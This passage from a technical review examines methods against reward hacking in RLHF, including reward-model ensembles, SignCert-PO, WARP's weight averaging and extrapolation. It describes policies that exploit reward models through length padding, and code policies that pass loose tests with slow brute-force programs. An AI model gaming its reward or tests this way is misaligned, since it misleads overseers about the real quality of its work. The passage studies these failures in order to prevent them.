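This suggests that changing what a reward model learns can help more than combining several models that have learned much the same thing. But accuracy is a poor guide to reward hacking, and BNRM's human evaluation was small. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, preferring the BNRM-trained policy in 51% of judgments and the original model in 31%. This shows that training improved the policy, but not that BNRM prevented more hacking than another reward model would have.

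Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and modify the policy's updates. Their RL algorithm uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline. The difference between an answer's reward and this baseline, A, is called the advantage, and errors that flip its sign push the policy in the wrong direction. They calculate how far the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to move to flip the sign:

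Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Here h contains the answer's last-layer features, and h̄ is their average over the group. An answer with unusual features and only a small advantage has a small Δ, so the sign of its advantage is unreliable. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much error to guard against. This gives unreliable answers less influence and reverses an answer's update if its Δ is below ε.

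On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with SignCert-PO beat human-written summaries in 60.0% of comparisons, according to a larger reward model, compared with 21.0% for ordinary RL. Most of this gap comes from hacking late in training, because the peak win rates were much closer, at 62.1% for SignCert-PO and 55.8% for ordinary RL. A developer who could recognize the peak and stop there would gain much less from SignCert-PO.

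SignCert-PO needs only a reward model with a linear final layer, which a weight-averaged model has. A developer could therefore use it with WARM to identify unreliable scores without running an ensemble.

### How reliable are baselines run by rival researchers?

The table collects tests in which researchers optimized a policy against several combined reward models and reported how well it did.

| Study | Policy and task | Combined models | Judge | Outcome |
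|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B, instructions, best-of-12,500 | Conservative ensembles, M = 5 | 7B reward model | Up to about 30% better than a single model with clean labels, 75% with noisy labels |
| Ono and colleagues | Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries, RL | Uncertainty-weighted ensemble, M = 3 | 8B reward model | 6.1% win rate; 21.0% for a single model |
| Ono and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions, RL | Uncertainty-weighted ensemble, M = 3 | 8B reward model | 38.3% win rate; 26.9% for a single model |
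| Fu and Xue | TinyLlama 1.1B, instructions, RL | Mean ensemble, M = 4 | GPT-4.1 nano | 17.6% wins and 22.0% losses against six-expert UMM-RM |
| Fu and Xue | TinyLlama 1.1B, instructions, RL | WARM, M = 3 | 13B reward model | Generally below UMM-RM with four or six experts |

The ensemble results vary widely. Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles always matched or outperformed a single reward model with PPO. Ono and colleagues found that an ensemble did worse than a single model in all four of their summarization settings and better in both of their instruction-following settings. The ensemble's 6.1% win rate was below the SFT model's 15.7%, so training had made the policy worse. Using three full-sized reward models instead of smaller ones didn't help.

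Part of the difference may come from how carefully each team tuned the ensemble. Ono and colleagues say they selected every method's settings by win rate, and they list the values they tried for ordinary RL, SignCert-PO and two other methods, but none for the ensemble's λ. They also describe the ensemble's penalty as proportional to the standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues used the variance, so a value of λ that works for one may not suit the other.

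InfoRM also had weaker results as a baseline than in its original paper. Miao and colleagues report that it consistently improved on a standard reward model when GPT-4 judged the answers. When Duan and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy's average accuracy on eight benchmarks stayed at 62.8%, the same as before training, while their own method reached 75.0%. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be correct.

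Researchers usually know their own method best and have more reason to tune it, so they may under-tune the methods they compare it with. WARM is especially likely to be under-tuned because its results depend on the probed layer, the number and variety of runs, and which runs the developer averages. Its scores may also be smaller in scale than a single model's, so a KL penalty that works best for another reward model can be too strong for WARM. Fu and Xue took their penalty of 0.01 from experiments by Coste and colleagues, which did not include WARM.

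## How does WARP average policies, and what does each stage do?

WARP keeps a single reward model as it is and changes how a developer trains the policy. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, present it as a counterpart to WARM, which has the same first author. WARP averages weights at three stages of training. It aims for a better KL-reward front, which means a higher reward at each level of KL from the SFT model. The full procedure is:

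1. Make M copies of the SFT model and train each one with RL on the same reward model, with the prompts in a different order for each run.
2. During each run, penalize KL from a moving average of that run's own weights, called the EMA anchor, instead of KL from the SFT model.
3. Merge the M trained policies with spherical interpolation (SLERP).
4. Move the merged policy part of the way back to the weights from which the runs started. This step is linear interpolation towards the initialization (LITI).
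5. Start M new runs from the result and repeat steps 2 to 4, for as many iterations as the computing budget allows.
6. After the last merge, interpolate between the SFT model and the merged policy, and pick the point with the preferred balance of reward and KL.

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, using conversation prompts. Unless they were testing a particular setting, they trained two policies with REINFORCE for 9,000 steps, with a batch size of 128 and a KL penalty c of 0.1. Their reward model was the largest available, so they had no larger model to supply a control reward, and their KL-reward fronts plot only the proxy reward.

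### Rewarded soups

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) had earlier averaged policies to combine different goals. It trained one policy for each of several rewards, all from the same starting weights, and then averaged the policies' weights in proportions the user picks after training. A user who cares mostly about whether summaries are complete, and somewhat about whether they are accurate, could combine 70% of a policy trained for completeness with 30% of one trained for accuracy. The usual alternative is to average the rewards, which requires a new training run for every set of proportions.

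Rewarded soups depend on a version of linear mode connectivity in which, for each reward, the averaged policy scores at least as high as the average of the original policies' scores. This held when the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on pairs of reward models for summarizing news and Reddit posts. With two training runs per pair, the rewarded soups produced fronts close to those from many separate runs on averaged rewards. Measured by the area between a front and an ideal point, where lower is better, the soups scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

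In one weight-averaging experiment, an image generator tuned on one model of aesthetic taste scored higher on that model after the researchers mixed in 10% or 20% of a generator tuned on another. WARP uses this effect, but all of its runs optimize the same reward.

### An anchor that follows the policy

After every training step, WARP updates the anchor's weights by

θ_EMA ← (1 − μ) · θ_EMA + μ · θ,

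where θ is the policy's current weights and μ is the update rate, normally 0.01. The anchor starts at the same weights as the policy, then follows it at a distance. To find that distance, suppose the policy moves by the same small vector v at every step and the anchor trails it by L. The policy's next step widens the gap to L + v, and the anchor then closes a fraction μ of it. The gap is steady when

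L = (1 − μ)(L + v), which gives L = v · (1 − μ)/μ.

At a rate of 0.01, the anchor settles 99 steps behind the policy after a few hundred steps. It trails by about 63 steps at step 100 and 94 at step 300. By step 9,000, the anchor is roughly where the policy was at step 8,901, while a fixed anchor would still be at step 0.

The penalty therefore limits how far the policy has moved recently and sets no fixed bound on its distance from the SFT model. Equations in Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, make this more precise. Close to the anchor, they approximate the KL as ½ δᵀFδ, where δ is the difference between the policy's weights and the anchor's. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. The penalty then pulls on the policy like a spring. Consider one direction in weight space with sensitivity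 s, a constant reward gradient g and a learning rate a:

- With a fixed anchor, the policy stops at a distance of g/(c·s), where the penalty's pull balances the reward's.
- With an EMA anchor, the policy settles into a steady speed of a·g/(1 + a·c·s/μ) per step and keeps going.

A stronger penalty slows the policy but never stops it. The formula depends only on the ratio c/μ, so doubling the penalty c should slow the policy exactly as much as halving the update rate μ. Ramé and colleagues tried both changes, raising c from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowering μ from 0.01 to 0.005. The two had similar effects, slowing training and slightly improving the KL-reward front. This agreement is encouraging because the formula assumes plain gradient steps and a constant gradient, while the runs used Adam.

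In Zhang and Ba's analysis, training with a moving anchor stays stable as long as a·c·s is below 2 − μ in the most sensitive direction. The limit for a fixed anchor is 2, so an update rate of μ = 0.01 barely lowers it, even though the policy and the anchor each move toward the other.

To test the anchor, Ramé and colleagues compared an EMA run with several runs that used the SFT model as a fixed anchor.

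| Anchor | Penalty c | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | Reward rose very fast, and KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, when the researchers stopped the run |
| SFT model | 0.01 | Matched the EMA run at low KL, then leveled off at a reward of about −0.46 |
| SFT model | 0.1 | Leveled off at a reward of about −0.62 |
| EMA | 0.1 | Best KL-reward front of the four |

Only the differences between these rewards are meaningful. An EMA anchor eases the usual trade-off between drift and learning, because the policy starts close to the SFT model and can move further from it as training goes on.

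Ramé and colleagues describe this comparison with an update rate of 0.1, which would put the anchor only 9 steps behind. This is probably a slip, because they give the rate as 0.01 in their general setup and state in the appendix that they used 0.01 for all EMA runs before testing other values.

The WARP paper gives two reasons for the moving-average anchor's success. First, the penalty loosens gradually. Second, an average of recent weights is often a better model than the latest weights, so the anchor acts as a teacher and the penalty pulls the policy towards its predictions. In support of the second reason, the paper reports that taking an exponential moving average of the weights of each policy trained with a fixed anchor gave a KL-reward front at least as good as the original policies'. The comparison doesn't include a run with a fixed anchor and a penalty that weakens over time, which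 would show how much loosening achieves without a teacher.

*SALSA* (2024) instead uses a fixed anchor, the average of two SFT models. Its policies trained with a penalty of 0.01, compared with 0.2 for ordinary PPO. At 0.01, ordinary PPO produced gibberish in the example the paper prints. The researchers had expected a broader region of good policies around the average than around either model.

Zhang and Ba have since used an EMA anchor to train reasoning models, but with a different KL penalty. WARP subtracts one KL term for the whole answer from the reward, which penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it. Zhang and Ba found that this didn't help with long chains of reasoning, so they penalize each token only for its own divergence. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their method solved 53.9% of a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, a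 widely used RL algorithm. This gain comes from the anchor and a new way of estimating KL together, so it doesn't show what the anchor contributes.

### Merging along an arc

A task vector is the difference between a policy's trained weights and its starting weights. SLERP merges two task vectors δ₁ and δ₂, with an angle Ω between them, by

θ_merged = θ_init + [sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω] · δ₂.

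WARP normally sets t to 0.5, so both policies count equally. It applies the formula separately to each of Gemma's 28 layers because the angle differs from layer to layer.

Ramé and colleagues measured these angles and found that most were close to 90°, while the two task vectors had similar lengths. At 90°, SLERP multiplies each task vector by sin 45°, or about 0.71. A linear merge multiplies each by 0.5. By Pythagoras' theorem, for two task vectors of length l:

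- SLERP: length = l · √(0.71² + 0.71²) = l
- Linear merge: length = l · √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 · l

The linear merge is 29% closer to the starting point than the policies it averages, and the shrinkage grows with the number of policies. Averaging five perpendicular task vectors leaves 45% of their length. SLERP keeps the full length however many policies it merges.

In this case, the two methods move the policy in exactly the same direction, but SLERP moves it 1.41 times as far. This extra distance is enough to explain most of the difference in their effects. Suppose that each policy alone gains the same reward, G, and has the same KL, K. To a first approximation, reward rises in proportion to distance along a given direction, and KL rises with the square of that distance. Let ρ measure how similar the two runs' changes to the policy's outputs are, from 0 for unrelated changes to 1 for identical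 ones. In terms of F, ρ is δ₁ᵀFδ₂ divided by 2K.

| | Linear merge | SLERP |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on each task vector | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Length of the merged task vector | 0.71 · l | l |
| Reward gain | G | 1.41 · G |
| KL from the starting policy | K · (1 + ρ)/2 | K · (1 + ρ) |

The measurements fit this pattern. Ramé and colleagues found that SLERP raised the reward above that of both original policies and slightly increased KL, while linear merging mainly lowered KL. According to the table, the slight increase in KL means ρ was small but above zero, so the two runs had changed the policy's outputs in mostly different ways. ρ can be above zero even with task vectors at 90°, because the angle depends equally on every weight, while KL depends mainly on the few directions to which the outputs are most sensitive.

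The approximation also suggests that merging helps more when the runs are less similar. If the developer shrinks the SLERP merge until its KL is back to K, the merge's reward gain is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times that of a single policy. This is 41% more if the runs are unrelated (ρ = 0), falling to no improvement if they are identical (ρ = 1). Actual gains should be smaller, because the reward flattens out as the policy improves.

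Ramé and colleagues tried stretching the linear merge to up to twice its original length, which should work about as well as SLERP if SLERP mostly just goes further. The stretched merge performed about as well as SLERP at low KL but fell behind in the high-reward region. For two policies whose task vectors are perpendicular in every layer, the two methods would give identical results, so the gap may come from layers with other angles. SLERP multiplies a linear merge by 1.31 in a layer where the angle is 80° and by 1.41 where it is 90°, while the stretched merge uses one factor throughout. SLERP also keeps the merged policy's distance from the start independent of M, the number of policies merged, so the same LITI setting works for any M.

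SLERP has to operate on task vectors to differ meaningfully from linear merging. The full weights of two fine-tuned policies are almost identical, so the angle between them is close to 0°, where the SLERP formula reduces to a linear merge. When Ramé and colleagues applied SLERP to the full weights, they got results very similar to those of linear merging.

The WARP paper interprets the 90° angles as a sign that the runs took different paths. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40° to 80°, and the paper suggests the difference may arise because RL policies learn from their own answers, while supervised models all imitate the same ones. This may be right, but two random vectors with millions of entries are also almost exactly perpendicular, so a 90° angle could mean either that the runs learned different useful things or that most of the change in their weights was noise.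 The merged policy's higher reward is better evidence that the runs learned something useful.

For more than two policies, WARP merges them one at a time, using t = 1/m for the m-th policy. The linear version of this rule would weight every policy equally, but the spherical version doesn't. With five perpendicular task vectors, it multiplies the first two by 0.54 each and the last by 0.31. Ramé and colleagues call this extension "certainly suboptimal" but report that the results varied little when they repeated the merge.

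The runs in each iteration differ only in the order of the prompts, which is less variety than WARM uses. More variety may help, since merging two policies, one trained with a penalty on long answers and one without, gave a better KL-reward front.

### Moving part of the way back

LITI takes the merged policy and moves it back towards the weights from which its runs started:

θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_init + η · θ_merged.

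Setting η = 1 gives the merged policy, and η = 0 gives the starting policy. Intermediate values give usable policies without further training, so a single merge produces a KL-reward front.

Moving back pays off if KL falls faster than reward. For a small task vector δ, and for KL from the starting policy,

- KL ≈ η² · ½ δᵀFδ
- reward gain ≈ η · (g · δ), where g is the gradient of the reward.

KL is at its minimum, zero, when the two policies are identical, so a small movement away from that point changes it only at second order in η. Reward is not at a maximum at the starting point, or RL could not improve it, so it can rise in proportion to η. With η = 0.3, the policy keeps about 9% of the KL and 30% of the reward gain. It keeps more of the gain if the reward flattens out towards the merged policy, and 51% if the reward curve is a parabola that peaks there.

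The 9% figure is only a local estimate. In their appendix, Ramé and colleagues derive the weaker result that the KL at η is at most η times the merged policy's KL, or 30% at η = 0.3. Their measured KL was convex in η but "almost linear", so the share remaining at η = 0.3 was probably much closer to 30% than to 9%.

The local estimate fails when RL has changed the policy's outputs a lot. Suppose the starting policy picks one of two words with equal probability, and training makes it favor one of them. If the log-odds of that word change in proportion to the weights, setting η to 0.3 gives:

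| Probability of the favored word after RL | Probability at η = 0.3 | Share of KL that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 9% |
| 99% | 80% | 30% |
| 99.99% | 94% | 68% |

When training makes the word almost certain, most of the change in weights comes after the word already dominates, and undoing that part has little effect on the output. WARP's policies reached KLs of tens of nats, far beyond the range where the local estimate holds. The last row also exceeds the appendix's limit of 30%. That limit depends on the assumption that averaging weights averages the two models' probabilities, whereas the example averages their log-odds.

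Ramé and colleagues found that the LITI front lies clearly above the straight line between the starting policy and the merged one, which is where it would lie if KL and reward both fell in exact proportion to η. Since KL is almost linear in η, most of the difference has to come from the reward. They found the reward to be concave in η, so the first part of the move towards the merged policy produces a more than proportional share of the gain.

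Stopping RL early also gives a policy with low KL, so it is more useful to compare LITI with the checkpoints of the training runs. The LITI fronts were consistently above these training trajectories too. Longer training improved the front even at low KL, as long as η was small enough. Training for longer and then interpolating back toward the initialization is therefore better than stopping early.

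Noise in training is one possible reason. Steady progress grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while random movement grows only with its square root. A policy trained for 9,000 steps and scaled back to 30% has made the same steady progress as one stopped at step 2,700, but it has only 55% as much random movement, which contributes about 30% as much KL. Ramé and colleagues instead favor an explanation from earlier work on image classifiers, that moving back recovers general features that fine-tuning had damaged. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

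When Ramé and colleagues applied LITI to a single policy, reward rose far less than when they applied it to two merged policies. First averaging four checkpoints from the same run, taken from steps 6,000 to 9,000, didn't help, which is consistent with WARM's weak results from averaging along one run. Merging more policies with SLERP kept improving the front up to five policies, the most they tried, while adding policies to a linear merge mainly lowered KL.

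*Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) offers some evidence that interpolation can replace a KL penalty during RL. It compares the two in training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. After 200 steps, the average score was 45.44 with interpolation and 40.64 with the penalty. With more inner updates per step, the interpolated run reached 46.14, while the run with the penalty collapsed after step 80 and scored zero. This method interpolates during training, whereas LITI acts only after RL has finished.

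### Starting again from the result

The policy at η = 0.3 becomes the starting point for the next iteration. If Δᵢ is the merged task vector from iteration i, the merged policy after I iterations is

θ_SFT + 0.3 · (Δ₁ + … + Δ_{I−1}) + Δ_I.

WARP thus removes 70% of each earlier iteration's movement and builds on the rest. Ramé and colleagues compare η to a learning rate for this outer loop. They draw the analogy from DiLoCo, in which separate groups of computers train copies of one model and only occasionally combine their updates.

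Drift from the SFT model still accumulates. Each iteration's runs and their anchors start from a policy that has already moved away from the SFT model, so the training objective doesn't measure the total distance from it. In the experiments, successive iterations had both higher rewards and higher KL. The final interpolation lets the developer give up some of that reward for a lower KL.

The choice of η depends on how much training will follow. Starting the second iteration from η = 0.5 gave better results at high KL, while 0.3 was better below a KL of about 65. A developer planning only one more iteration might prefer the higher value, which starts further along. Merging all four policies from this test, two from each starting point, worked better still but required twice as many runs. The front changed little whether LITI moved back towards the start of the current iteration or towards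 the SFT model.

Ramé and colleagues ran five iterations of WARP, training two policies in each. Every iteration improved the KL-reward front, but the gains shrank after the first few, and in side-by-side comparisons with other models the policies stopped improving after the third. To save computation, they also cut training from 9,000 steps in the first iteration to 5,000 in the last two, which may explain some of the slowdown.

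## Does averaging policies prevent reward hacking, or only limit drift?

WARP's experiments show that averaging policies raises the proxy reward at a given KL. They don't show directly whether averaging prevents reward hacking, because a hacking policy also inflates the proxy reward. The experiments had no control reward because the proxy was already the largest reward model available. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is accurate only at low KL and that a policy further from the SFT model can hack it.

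A policy can earn a higher proxy reward at the same KL by writing better answers or by exploiting the reward model more efficiently. The KL-reward front looks the same in both cases. Gao and colleagues found, for example, that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged. WARP's EMA anchor also changes the KL penalty, so it could have the same effect.

In WARP's experiments, the policies wrote longer text as KL rose, and at equal KL the third iteration's text was longer than the first's. Ramé and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, since reward models often score longer answers higher. Some of the higher reward at a given KL probably comes from length, but they don't estimate how much.

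A control model doesn't have to be larger than the proxy, as long as it makes different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from separate pre-training runs make different mistakes even when they are the same size. A smaller model from another pre-training run could therefore have given at least a rough check.

### How outside tests rated WARP

Ramé and colleagues also compared their policies' answers with those of three open models from Mistral AI, on prompts held out from training. An answer scored 1.5 if it was much better than the other model's, 1 if better, 0.5 if slightly better and 0 for a tie, with negative scores for worse answers. The table shows the average scores.

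| Policy | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, first release (1.0) | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B, second release (1.1) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| REINFORCE with EMA anchor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
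| WARP, iteration 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The most informative comparison for merging is between REINFORCE with the EMA anchor and WARP's first iteration. WARP scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher, about the gain if one answer in eight went from a tie to slightly better. Two more iterations added 0.03 to 0.05. These gains are small, but they suggest that at least part of the extra reward from merging reflects better answers. However, the description of the test doesn't name the judge, and a judge that also favored long answers would have rewarded some of the same exploits.

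After the third iteration, the KL-reward front kept improving but these scores did not. The table has no error bars, so the slight declines may be noise. But proxy reward also rises while judged quality stays flat at the top of Gao and colleagues' curve, just before quality starts to fall.

The effect of the EMA anchor on judged quality is unclear, because the table has no policy trained with a fixed anchor.

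Ramé and colleagues then tested the third iteration's policy on six standard benchmarks, without giving it worked examples first.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Programming | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |
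| BBH | Varied difficult questions | 53.1 | 58.8 |

WARP's average benchmark score is 5.5 points higher. A policy can't raise this score by exploiting a reward model, so it is more independent than a judge's preferences. But a policy that pads its answers or flatters the user can still solve mathematics problems, so benchmarks reveal lost abilities better than they reveal reward hacking.

The comparison with Gemma 1.1 also doesn't isolate the effect of merging. Gemma 1.1 is a separate release, and its training may have differed in the reward model, the prompts and the amount of RL. WARP's first three iterations used six training runs with 46,000 steps in total. To isolate the effect of merging, the table would also need benchmark scores for the SFT model and for a single policy trained on the same reward model, ideally with as much computation as WARP.

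### Can a policy hack its reward at low KL?

Low KL does not guarantee little hacking, so without a control reward, WARP's front is not good evidence that averaging prevents hacking. KL measures how much a policy's outputs have changed, whatever the change is. Suppose the SFT model uses some trick in one answer out of 1,000. A policy that uses it in 10% of answers and otherwise behaves the same has a KL of only 0.37 nats. If it uses the trick in every answer, the KL is 6.9 nats. At a KL of 65 nats, which WARP's policies reached, a policy could use nine unrelated tricks of this kind in every answer.

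Reward hacking can also occur with best-of-N sampling at low KL. In the artificial test by Khalaf and colleagues, softening the choice already helped at about 50 samples, where the KL is at most 2.9 nats.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that in the worst case KL gives no protection at all. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the reward model's error. What matters is how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

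e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0.

Their theorem shows that if a starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average reward above the target while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays below the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence can't improve it much, so nearly all of the extra reward is error.

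Suppose the reward model overrates a fraction 1/x³ of the SFT model's answers by more than x points. If a new policy writes such answers with probability 10/x, the reward model overrates its answers by at least 10 points on average. The last column shows the KL for a light-tailed error, where the fraction is e^(−x) instead.

| Overrating, x | Share of SFT answers | Share of new policy's answers | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
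|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the KL needed to gain the same 10 points of false reward falls as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme answers. With a light tail, the KL needed stays close to 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues show that the problem also arises without KL, when one simply keeps answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, then under slightly stronger conditions, raising the threshold eventually brings no gain in true quality.

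The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that RL finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to raise both reward and KL. One of WARP's 9,000-step runs also samples only about 1.15 million answers, so it would almost certainly never sample an answer that the SFT model writes once in a billion times. The policy would have to reach such an answer gradually, through milder versions of the same exploit. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophic case.

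Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and with Starling 7B-alpha, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs found nothing that would make the catastrophe practical. Using the best one in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues point out that they couldn't search every possible input, and that light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

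This is reassuring only about the extreme case. Their theory also implies that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty should raise the optimal policy's true quality indefinitely. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and quality are not independent, since the features that earn a policy undeserved reward also make its answers worse.

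Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can stop selection from raising quality. In an example from the paper, quality V has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high proxy reward then almost always comes from an ordinary answer with a large error. The paper gives the limit of expected quality as 0, but it should be 1, because ordinary answers with higher V need a slightly smaller error to reach the same proxy reward. With either limit, expected quality levels off however strong the selection.

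Kwa and colleagues also discuss a developer who holds KL fixed and keeps increasing the reward. In their toy model, the policy's hacked answers become more extreme, and KL stays fixed mostly because the quality of its other answers falls. This is directly relevant to WARP, because a KL-reward front compares policies at fixed KL.

### Moving back towards the starting policy

Moving the merged policy back toward its initialization with LITI improves its answers only if training had already gone too far. Suppose true quality follows η(1.2 − η) on the line from the initialization (η = 0) to the merged policy (η = 1). Quality peaks at η = 0.6, and the merged policy has 56% of the peak gain while the policy at η = 0.3 has 75%, so moving back helps. If quality follows η(3 − η) instead, it is still rising at the merged policy, and moving back to η = 0.3 loses about 60% of the gain. The proxy reward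 could look identical in both cases.

A developer could choose η with a modest number of outside judgments, since trying another value requires no training. Similarly, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several models with adjustable weights and uses gold rewards for a small calibration sample to tune the weights against reward hacking. Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, reference solutions can replace the gold rewards.

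*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the closest earlier work on moving back, studied the abilities that a language model forgets when developers train it on human preferences. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on its own best-of-N answers. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension got worse, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

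Interpolating between the weights from before and after preference training gave a better trade-off between reward and lost ability than nearly all the other remedies tested, which included early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, LoRA, and training the model to imitate its earlier predictions. It also beat a KL penalty in experiments with PPO. Mixing pre-training data into training did worse than interpolation on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pre-training data as preference data.

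The effect depended on which layers the researchers interpolated. Interpolating only the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They suggest that early layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that both kinds of task can use. Their method, HMA (heterogeneous model averaging), therefore gives the early, middle and late layers different mixing ratios and picks the combination with the highest reward.

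These results support the claim that WARP preserves abilities. There is less evidence that averaging prevents reward hacking. When the researchers averaged different layers of Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, a separate preference model called PairRM showed similar trends to their own reward model. GPT-4 preferred HMA's answers to those of a GPT-4 baseline 9.32% of the time, up from 8.10% for the original Zephyr. For a second Zephyr model, the rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. GPT-4 isn't fully independent here either, because Zephyr-7B-β learned from preference labels that GPT-4 had written.

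### Moving past the trained policy

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, went the other way. Their method, ExPO, continues along the line from the SFT model, θ₀, through the trained policy, θ₁:

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀).

In LITI's terms, this sets η to 1 + α. If true quality is still rising along this line at θ₁, a small further step should raise it, but if θ₁ is past the peak, the same step should lower it. ExPO therefore takes little compute to test whether a policy is past the peak, provided the judge is independent.

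Zheng, Wang and colleagues tried it on twelve open models that others had trained with RL or directly on preference pairs. They picked α between 0.1 and 0.5 using a reward model not used to train those models, then had GPT-4 compare the answers with a baseline. All twelve models improved, so by this measure none had passed its peak.

But length accounts for much of the improvement. The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, also reports a win rate that corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers. Across the twelve models, extrapolation raised the ordinary win rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points and the corrected one by 2.1. For internlm2-20b, the gains were 10.1 and 2.4 points. The researchers warn that ExPO amplifies whatever a policy learned in training, including a bias towards length.

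Undertrained policies gained the most. A policy trained on 20% of the preference data rose from 12.9% to 21.3% on the corrected measure, overtaking the policy trained on all of the data, which scored 17.3%. A policy stopped early in training has presumably learned more of the useful direction than of the exploits, though the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Zephyr-7B-β appears in both this study and the one on the alignment tax. Extrapolating away from the SFT model raised its ordinary win rate from 10.2% to 11.1%, while HMA raised it from 8.10% to 9.32% by moving part of the way back toward the SFT model. If quality has a single peak along the line through the two models, at most one direction can improve the model. HMA may resolve this conflict because it uses different ratios for different layers and so leaves the line. But the two studies' scores for the unmodified model differ by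 2.1 points, more than either gain, so neither result is strong evidence about where this model's peak lies.

### What happens to a known exploit

The most direct test of hacking before and after merging comes from programming, where solutions can be checked by running them instead of using a learned judge. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained policies on competition problems with rewards that were easy or hard to exploit. Under the reward R_k, a program succeeded if it passed every test whose input was shorter than 10^k, so slow brute-force programs could earn full reward when k was small. The strictest reward used all the tests.

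The policies started from the same SFT model and differed only in the reward. The researchers ran each policy's programs on the full tests for held-out problems. On hard problems, policies with loose rewards wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while policies with strict rewards wrote more that gave wrong answers or crashed. The share of problems solved hardly changed.

Interpolating between a loosely trained and a strictly trained policy reproduced this trade-off. As the mixture moved towards the strict policy, slow programs became less common and wrong ones more common, while the solve rate barely changed. Averaging an exploiting policy with one that exploited less therefore produced an intermediate amount of exploitation.

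Extrapolating past the strict policy produced fewer slow programs than any trained policy did, but wrong programs became more common. The solve rate held up until the extrapolation went beyond either policy by about half the distance between them. Much further out, the policies often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models both showed this pattern, although the smaller one tolerated less extrapolation.

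Some slow programs might also have been wrong, which would exaggerate the trade-off. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues checked this by allowing 100 times as much running time and asking a language model to judge the programs that still didn't finish. They reclassified 5% to 32% of the resource failures as correctness failures, and the trade-off remained.

Extrapolation also produced real speedups. A policy extrapolated a full step past the strict one wrote programs that ran 1.14 times as fast on average across 141 problems that both solved (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). On problems where the strict policy's solutions took more than a second, the extrapolated policy's programs ran 1.30 times as fast. So extrapolation suppressed the exploit and made some correct programs faster, but it did not increase the number of problems solved.

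This works because the developer knows the exploit and can train a policy that uses it more. The difference between the loose and strict policies then gives a direction to move away from. WARP's runs all optimize the same reward, so the difference between them gives no such direction.

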